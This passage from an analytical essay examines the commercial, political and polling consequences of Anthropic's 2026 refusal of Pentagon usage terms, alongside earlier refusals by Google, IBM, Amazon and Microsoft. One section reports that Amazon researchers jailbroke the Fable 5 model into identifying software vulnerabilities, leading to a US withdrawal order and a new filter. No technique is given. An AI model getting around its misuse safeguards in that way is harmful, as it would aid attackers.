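Claude's share reached about 17 percent in May. Apptopia then added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowered every other app's share. With Meta AI included, Claude had 16.6 percent in July and 14.4 percent in August. The August decline was real, because Claude's daily users also fell, to 12.4 percent below their June peak. Monthly downloads were 57 percent below their March high.

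Claude's share multiplied by about two and a half in February and again in March, although only the last two days of February came after the public refusal. This suggests that something else had already started the growth. Apptopia's March brief mainly credited product improvements and app-install campaigns. It noted that Claude had been climbing since late January and that the share of users who stopped using it had fallen from 55 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in February.

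Anthropic was also advertising heavily. Its Super Bowl advertisements in early February raised Claude's daily users by 11 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Huang put Anthropic's first-quarter US advertising spending at almost thirteen times the level of a year earlier.

Apptopia's explanation accounts for the long climb better than for the sudden jump. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14 percent on the Friday and fell 13 percent on the Saturday, just as Claude's were jumping, and neither product had changed enough overnight to cause that shift. Keeping up the same growth rate from a larger base also takes many more new users. Claude's daily users rose by 167 percent in March, which Apptopia's head of research called "a step function, not a trend line" in the April brief. Exactly how much of the rise was due to the dispute cannot be determined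 from these figures, but the dispute probably brought in users sooner and kept growth from slowing.

The two measurement companies disagree about where Claude's users came from. Huang wrote that many people who deleted ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, while Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. In May, 65.8 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3 percent in January. Both accounts can be true if a small group left ChatGPT and a larger group began using Claude alongside it. According to Apptopia's July brief, people who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other three pairings Apptopia examined, users who tried a second chatbot spent more time in the first one.

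Website traffic followed a similar path. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that visits to claude.ai rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million a month from May. Very little of this traffic came from clicks on advertisements, but advertising may still have contributed, because someone who sees a television commercial and types in Claude's address counts as a direct visitor.

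Similarweb, the analytics company behind those figures, also found that 45 percent of new visitors were still using the site after six months, up from 25 percent. This is a good sign for Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about the people who arrived during the dispute, because by the end of August only those who had joined by the end of February had reached six months. Most of them had probably come before the refusal.

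Claude's size relative to ChatGPT depends heavily on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than four-fifths of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September, over twice its April share of daily US app users in Apptopia's data. The session count includes web use and gives more weight to people who open a chatbot many times a day. Claude was far behind ChatGPT on both measures.

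### Revenue and valuation

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put business customers at 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in June and counted more than 1,000 that paid over $1 million a year. App rankings and website visits mostly miss these customers because many of them use Claude through their own software or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Apptopia noted that Claude's share among businesses was much larger than its 17 percent share of the US consumer app market.

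Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and about $14 billion in February. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), citing unnamed people, reported on 3 March that the run rate had recently passed $19 billion. The ban was then four days old, so most of that increase must have come before it. By late May the run rate was $47 billion.

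The company's accounts confirm that the growth was not just one good month annualized. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to press reports on the prospectus collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, more than in the entire first half. But growth had slowed by then and costs had jumped, leaving Anthropic with an operating loss for the quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

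Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and about $965 billion in late May. AlgeriaTech reported that OpenAI, which reached a deal with the Pentagon, had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic had therefore overtaken OpenAI after refusing the Pentagon's terms. In early November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cited media reports that Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

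Revenue growth is enough to explain the higher valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February, before the dispute, and about 21 times in May, after it. Such ratios often fall as a company grows, so the drop doesn't prove that the dispute worried investors, but it also doesn't support the idea that they paid extra for Anthropic's principles.

OpenAI's results in this period were mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentioned reports that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it faced a "vertical wall of demand". By late October, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI's revenue as accelerating and suggested that its finances might prove stronger than Anthropic's.

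### Did refusing pay?

Anthropic became better known after the dispute, and it earned more in one quarter than in the previous two combined, so it did not lose its place in the market. Some commentators concluded that the dispute had helped the company. Quartz called what followed the designation "less a corporate crisis than a coming-out party". But the timing alone does not show that Anthropic succeeded because it refused.

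The timing of the revenue growth gives the claim little support. The run rate grew by about 45 percent a month between the end of 2025 and early March, then by roughly 35 percent a month until late May. If the refusal had brought in a great deal of new business, one might expect growth to have sped up. The slower rate doesn't show that the refusal did harm either, because a high percentage is harder to sustain as revenue rises. Anyone who credits the refusal for the spring growth would also have to explain why it didn't cause the slowdown in the third quarter.

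The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* attributed the company's growth up to early March particularly to Claude Code, a programming tool that had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Customers that had chosen Claude before the dispute were also spending more. PitchBook estimated that they were spending at least $140 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

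Anthropic has grown so fast that a substantial loss from the refusal could go unnoticed. It earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up about 1,180 percent from about $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. If the refusal had cost it $500 million, in line with the lower of its finance chief's two forecasts, complying would have raised the increase to about 1,200 percent. Nobody could detect a loss or gain of that size from the accounts.

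Because Lin's injunction was in force from late March, revenue after that also says little about what a lasting ban would have done.

OpenAI, which signed a Pentagon deal, is an imperfect comparison for Anthropic because it depends more on consumers and because the dispute affected it too, through the boycott. Google's Gemini is a somewhat better comparison for the weekend of the refusal, since Google was not involved in the talks. Lee found that Gemini's US downloads rose 9 percent, after rising by an average of 2 percent a day. Claude's much larger jump suggests that the dispute brought it new users. But the dispute may have affected Gemini's downloads too, since some people leaving ChatGPT may have switched to it.

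If Anthropic had a run rate of $47 billion and business customers provided 80 percent of it, consumers provided about $9.4 billion a year. The refusal would have had to account for about one dollar in nineteen of that consumer revenue to bring in $500 million. This is quite possible, given the surge in sign-ups, and any business customers who came because of the refusal would add to the total. Making up for the "multiple billions" in the finance chief's broader forecast would be much harder, since $3 billion is almost a third of all consumer revenue.

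Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. Many of the new users had free accounts, which cost Anthropic money to serve. Particle News reported that by late May, demand was already straining Anthropic's supply of computing power and the company was renting a large data centre linked to Elon Musk. A shortage makes new free users less valuable, because they compete with paying customers for computing power. It also makes losing a contract less costly, because Anthropic can sell the capacity to another customer.

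### Staff

Refusing may have helped Anthropic recruit and keep people who cared about its restrictions, and signing may have made this harder for OpenAI. Protesters wrote "please stand up for civil liberties" on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices, according to CNN's story on KQ2. An employee who agreed with them could look for work at a fast-growing competitor in the same city.

Total hires and departures at either company would be a poor measure of this effect. Anthropic's valuation rose two and a half times between February and late May, which made a job paid partly in shares more attractive regardless of an applicant's view of the Pentagon. Employees who expected a stock market listing also had a financial reason to stay. A resignation is better evidence if the person publicly gives military work as the reason. Comparing the choices of people with job offers from both companies before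 and after 27 February would be better still, provided neither company changed its pay much in between.

### A better test

Anthropic's customer records could show much more than its total revenue. The simplest test would divide business customers into those that had government contracts before the dispute and those that had none, then compare how their spending on Claude changed:

effect of the ban = growth in spending by exposed customers − growth in spending by unexposed customers.

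Suppose each group spent $100 million in the months before the ban. Afterwards, the exposed group spends $160 million and the unexposed group spends $200 million. The exposed customers would have spent $40 million more if they had kept pace with the others, but total revenue would show only a rise from $200 million to $360 million.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Defence companies may adopt AI more slowly than software companies, so the first check is whether the two groups' spending grew at similar rates before February. If the ban caused the gap, the gap should also have opened after 27 February and begun to narrow after Lin's injunction on 26 March, at least for customers whose government work was civilian.

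The comparison would still miss part of the cost, because some customers without government work also hesitated, including the one that paused a $15 million deal. If such customers cut their spending too, the gap between the two groups understates the damage. The comparison also would not measure goodwill, which could have raised spending in both groups. Measuring goodwill would require checking whether companies that have no government work and buy several developers' models moved spending towards Claude after the refusal. Amazon and Google are well placed to check this because they sell Claude alongside other models through their cloud services.

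Anthropic could compare consumers who signed up for Claude between 27 February and 5 March with those who joined in early February. If the later group were just as likely to be paying six months after signing up, the surge brought in lasting customers. If most of them had left, the surge was largely a protest against OpenAI. The test would still miscount some people, because someone who signed up during the surge might have joined a month later anyway.

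## Standing with the White House, agencies, Congress and the public

Anthropic had opponents in the White House well before it refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal made relations far worse, but within two months officials wanted the company's help with a powerful new model. In a dispute in June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. There is only weak evidence that this was further punishment for the refusal, although it looked that way at first.

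### Regulation and use restrictions as separate causes

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to a company's own advantage. People who make this charge usually reason that a large developer can afford to comply with safety laws that would ruin a small one, so it gains by frightening legislators into passing them.

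Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder Sacks was replying to, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The quoted passages from Sacks do not mention surveillance or weapons.

Anthropic and the administration had other policy disputes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reported that the company had promoted a safety bill in California while the White House was preparing an order to override state AI laws. In January 2026, Amodei compared letting China buy American AI chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also sought allies, spending $3.1 million on lobbying in a year and putting a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump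 on its board. It explored an investment from a fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, but the fund declined.

For more than four months after Sacks's post, Anthropic openly disagreed with the White House over regulation and still kept its government contracts. The ban came on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for accepting "all lawful uses". Anthropic's support for regulation was therefore not enough to bring sanctions, and its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms almost certainly triggered them.

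That week, Trump also accused Anthropic of endangering troops. Amodei replied, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), that the company was patriotic and had been the first AI startup to serve the defence community in a classified setting. Michael wrote that Amodei had a "God-complex". A defence official said that in a nuclear missile attack, for example, the Pentagon would have to phone Anthropic for an exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence uses.

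It is harder to tell whether the refusal alone would have provoked such severe sanctions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the obvious solution was to cancel the contract. Older grievances may explain why officials went further. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". An unnamed person familiar with the military's AI work told The Washington Post that the administration was looking for ways to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all". These are outsiders' impressions, and Judge Lin instead found that the government was retaliating for public criticism. No leading developer had refused the Pentagon's term while staying out of the debate on regulation, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's.

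In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Sacks criticized OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI developers, not a system of government approvals. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon did not protect it from his criticism. Sacks's hostility seems to depend on what a company says about regulation, not on what it sells to the military.

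His position has some merit, because a developer that believes its models are dangerous can slow down without waiting for a law. But if it slows down alone, it has the same problem as a developer that keeps a use restriction alone, because its rivals do not have to follow.

### Cooperation over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. It coordinated the release with US national security agencies and at first gave access to only 12 American technology and financial companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar capabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's relations with the government appeared to be improving at the time.

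The White House had practical reasons to want this. On 17 April, an official said that Trump's chief of staff would meet Amodei to discuss Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were reportedly starting to use the model around then. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation and adopt Mythos (Axios, *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026). Officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for AI policy (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

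Anthropic had kept both of its restrictions, which evidently did not stop the White House from working with it on cyber defence, an area neither restriction affected. But Anthropic could recover some standing partly because officials thought they needed its model. A developer that kept similar restrictions but had an ordinary product would have had less to offer.

### The June export restrictions

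On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, Herrera and Nolan reported. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

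Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived that evening. It required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

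The stated reason was national security. Lutnick gave no details in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but officials cited the jailbreak and the company's reaction to it. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that he had refused.

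Officials also worried about foreign access to the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

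Anthropic had a good technical answer to the government's concern about the jailbreak. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Still, officials had reason to take a failure of the safeguards seriously, because Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without them.

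#### Whether the refusal played a part

Hegseth linked the two disputes himself. Two days after the restrictions, he boasted that the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic for good and added that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). But he was using the episode to justify his earlier decision, and the restrictions came from Lutnick's department. Herrera and Nolan offer a more plausible link: the Pentagon dispute had deepened animosity towards Anthropic among Trump's technology officials, which may have made them less willing to accept its assurances in June.

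The evidence against a direct link between the two disputes is stronger. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, while officials in June thought it had restricted Fable 5 too little. A White House official also told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", but this official had an interest in denying retaliation, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes similar failures of communication in both disputes.

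The terms that ended the dispute also suggest that officials were not trying to reverse the February refusal. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that government testers had rejected an earlier set of changes. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments concerned surveillance or autonomous weapons, even though the company's flagship product would have given officials strong leverage to seek concessions on both.

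OpenAI faced a similar obstacle despite its Pentagon deal. When the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company had daily technical talks with the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by 10 July both companies' newest models had received official approval before wide release. The comparison is imperfect, because delaying a launch does less damage than withdrawing a product that customers already use. Only a similar jailbreak report about a rival's released model would show whether Anthropic got harsher treatment.

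This evidence does not justify counting the loss of both models for nearly three weeks as a penalty for the refusal. Distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute may have contributed, but nobody has shown that the government acted because of the two restrictions.

### Divided officials and the FTC's demands

Trump's own view changed within days. When Axios (2026) asked him in June whether he considered Anthropic or Amodei a threat to national security, he answered "not now, but a week ago, maybe". Trump had met Amodei at the G7 summit in the meantime and thought Amodei had responded responsibly.

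The company's contacts in the administration were changing too. Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and Lutnick had gained influence, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took a larger part in talks with the White House. At a G20 meeting in September, he publicly praised a post in which Trump had promoted data centres. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick said that week. "They've done what we asked." Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, called this a remarkable turnaround. Lutnick's remark presumably referred to the June dispute, since Anthropic had not accepted the Pentagon's terms.

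The next day, 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, contradicting the impression of a general peace. Lin's August judgment did not cover the Section 4713 designation, although the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* made the post sound like defiance of her ruling. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, drew the more useful conclusion that the administration was not fully aligned.

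On 27 September, two days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation, Trump had dinner with Amodei. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). Trump had spent the previous weeks dismissing Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The dinner did not quickly change the Pentagon's position, and Anthropic went back to court on 13 October to ask for a rehearing.

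That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic. It had also subpoenaed OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios. Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute cannot explain an investigation that also covers OpenAI, which signed. The refusal could still affect how hard the agency presses each company, but showing that would require comparing the demands.

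### Congress, former officials and the Pentagon's defenders

Some of Anthropic's support in Congress came from its policy positions and had little to do with its use restrictions. After meeting Amodei in February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she would introduce a bill to sharply limit exports of AI chips to China. The bill would not protect a developer that refused a Pentagon contract term, and an alliance with a prominent Democrat was unlikely to please the White House.

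In March a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate why the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One signatory was the policy chief of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that described the letter in a press release (ARI, 2026). ARI favours rules for military AI, so its support is better evidence of who Anthropic's allies are than of opinion in the armed forces.

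The Pentagon's defenders concentrated on who should decide how the military fights. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, welcomed the September ruling. For Eastman, the central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said in February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for all lawful purposes. If so, the restrictions would have limited the military little in practice, but its defenders could reply that a private company should not have a veto even over things the government does not plan to do.

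In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2026) agreed that the state, not a company's usage policy, should determine lawful military use, and that the Pentagon could therefore seek new terms. But he thought it was wrong to retaliate with sanctions against a company that declined them. He noted that Hegseth's January memorandum allowed 180 days to rewrite contracts, while the designation came after 53. He also criticised the Pentagon for cutting its own testing requirements; wider contractual rights don't help much if the buyer cannot tell how well a model works.

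### Opinion polls

In four polls, more respondents supported limits than unrestricted military access. Morning Consult conducted two of them, the *Flash Survey* (2026), which the think tank ITIF commissioned two days before the ban, and a poll that Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned the following week (Morning Consult, 2026). The other two were a poll released by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

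| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Morning Consult for ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Should the military have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons? | Yes 66%, no 18%, not sure 16% |
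| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | No 53% |
| Same poll | Same sample | And for analysing Americans' personal data? | No 66% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |

The questions measure different things. A voter can want the military to have safeguards, as in the second poll, and still think Congress should write them instead of a vendor. The Change Research question is closest to the actual dispute and produced the lowest support for limits. In the Demand Progress poll, opposition to compelled access was 13 points higher when the purpose was analysing Americans' data, which suggests that the surveillance restriction is easier to defend in public than one on military operations.

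Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures contradict this. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 percent to 4 and independents by 60 to 17, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Some Trump voters argued that a company that takes government money should not dictate how the government uses its product. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to eat right-handed. The Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions when it signed the original contract, which weakens this argument, but it is a common intuition that buyers should decide how to use what they have bought.

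Republicans seemed less hostile when the question left out Hegseth. In the ITIF poll, 65 percent of them said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products, even against the government's wishes. Of the Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44 percent considered penalising Anthropic necessary for national security and 39 percent called it overreach. Naming Hegseth may have led Republicans to answer out of party loyalty, but the ban, which came between the two polls, could also have changed their minds.

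Two days before the ban, 56 percent of adults in the ITIF poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many answers to the later polls probably depended on how the pollster described it. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) reported praise for Anthropic across party lines, but the pollster told respondents in the question that the company had refused to allow mass surveillance and been blacklisted, before asking what they thought of AI in war.

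Public sympathy may have helped Anthropic win consumers, but it offered little protection from the government. The officials who imposed the sanctions answered to a Republican president, whose voters mostly sided with the Pentagon when the choice was between Anthropic and Hegseth.

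## Refusals by other AI developers

Several larger companies turned down military, police or intelligence work before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and no government responded with anything like the ban of February 2026. Google gave up a drone contract in 2018. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to US police in 2020, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit. Anthropic itself stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies before it refused the Pentagon.

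These cases are only rough parallels to the Pentagon dispute. Google withdrew from work it was doing itself, and Anthropic's rule on China concerns who the customers are rather than how they use Claude. Microsoft's 2025 decision is the closest parallel because the company enforced a use restriction against an existing military customer.

### Google, Project Maven and JEDI

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to analyse drone footage. Google joined that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal its role by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played the contract down as worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

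More than 4,600 Google employees signed a petition against the company's Maven contract with the Pentagon and at least 13 resigned, according to a source quoted by Firstpost. Executives answered that the tools served non-offensive purposes and would help save lives. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) described Maven as part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, so letting the contract lapse also put later sales at risk.

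A week later Google published its AI principles, including the pledge not to build AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a ten-year Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Because Google could not have done all of the work, it gave up less by withdrawing than the $10 billion suggests.

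Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018. Maven, at $250 million a year, would have added less than 0.2 percent to that, and the full JEDI contract, spread evenly over ten years, would have added about 0.7 percent.

The Maven estimate was probably realistic. Palantir now sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System, which scans satellite and drone feeds for possible targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to nearly $1.3 billion over five years, or roughly $250 million a year. Palantir's product does more than Google's did, and the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling, but Google clearly gave up a business that grew. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), the military later used Claude through the same Palantir platform. Anthropic therefore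 earned money from a programme that Google's staff had rejected.

The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract turned out to be worth very little to anyone. Microsoft won it in October 2019 (Harney, 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*), but Amazon challenged the award and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. If Google had stayed in the bidding and won, it might also have spent two years in court.

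Political criticism of Google was loud but brief. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump then complained on Twitter that Google was helping China's military but not America's. Later that month he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and said Pichai was totally committed to the US military. The government did not bar Google from contracts or tell other companies to stop dealing with it.

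Google had always meant to keep doing some defence work. Within days of its withdrawal from JEDI, Google executive Aileen Black said the company was still pursuing Pentagon cloud contracts open to several suppliers, Edwards (2018) reported. When the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, it planned a replacement open to several suppliers, and its acting technology chief named Google as a company that might qualify, according to Israel Hayom (2021). In December 2022 Google won a place on the new contract, worth up to $9 billion in total, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google's pledge on weapons remained in force until February 2025, but it ruled out only certain uses of the company's AI, so Google could sell the Pentagon ordinary computing without breaking it.

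### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies gave up selling facial recognition to US police within four days. IBM went furthest, with its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, telling Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition to anyone. Two days later Amazon announced that police could not use its Rekognition service for a year, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

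None of these companies gave up much revenue. Smith said that Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to US police departments, so it lost only possible future sales. Amazon did have police customers, but one of the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, reportedly paid only about $7 a month for its searches. The potential benefit to the companies' reputations therefore outweighed the lost sales.

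Police could still buy from specialists, which had already been their main suppliers. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photos copied from the web, kept selling to police. It claimed about 2,400 US law enforcement agencies as users in 2020 and about 3,100 by late 2021. The company's counts may include agencies that only tried the product. Investors put $30 million into Clearview in July 2021. The withdrawals of 2020 evidently did not shrink the market, but they may not have helped Clearview much either, because the three companies had been minor suppliers.

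Privacy law limited Clearview more than its competitors' example did. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric data law by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to do business in Illinois, including with the state's police, for five years.

The refusals lasted but were narrow in scope. Congress passed no law within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included facial matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon's pause covered use by the police but did not extend to foreign armies. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, summarising a November 2026 investigation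 by The Guardian, describes leaked documents on the Israeli army's use of Rekognition early in the Gaza war. The army reportedly used it to look for hostages and identify people suspected of terrorism.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store the calls of an entire population (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

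Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Because the company also promises not to read customers' content, its investigators searched Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages instead of the recordings. They found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Smith (2025) thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain itself.

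The contractual restriction therefore worked only because outsiders exposed the breach. According to IHRB, an earlier internal review had cleared the company, partly because the employees in Israel who knew the most disclosed the least. Anthropic has the same problem with its Pentagon restrictions because it cannot see how the department uses Claude. Journalists are also much less likely to learn what happens on a classified network.

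#### Where the data went

Up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings were hurriedly moved off Microsoft's servers in a Dutch data centre after The Guardian's article came out, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Unnamed sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered questions about it.

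Later evidence makes the move to Amazon plausible but does not confirm it. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud, but it cites only press reports from the time, so it adds no independent support. Leaked documents described in The Jerusalem Post indicate that Israel had sent Amazon large volumes of data in recent years, including sensitive intelligence. However, the 3.5 million photographs central to that story date from early 2024, more than a year before the cut-off, and went to a data centre near Tel Aviv. They show that Amazon was already a supplier but do not establish that it received the phone calls.

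Israeli military officials told local newspapers that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the army's operational capabilities were unharmed. Officials were unlikely to admit a serious loss, but a customer with several weeks' warning and large cloud contracts with two other companies can probably replace storage without much trouble.

#### What it cost Microsoft

Microsoft has not published how much revenue it lost. The only figure in circulation is The Guardian's estimate that Israeli military intelligence spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support during the war. That excludes storage and software, so it is not the full value of the contract. But even a loss of $100 million would have been less than 0.04 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $282 billion.

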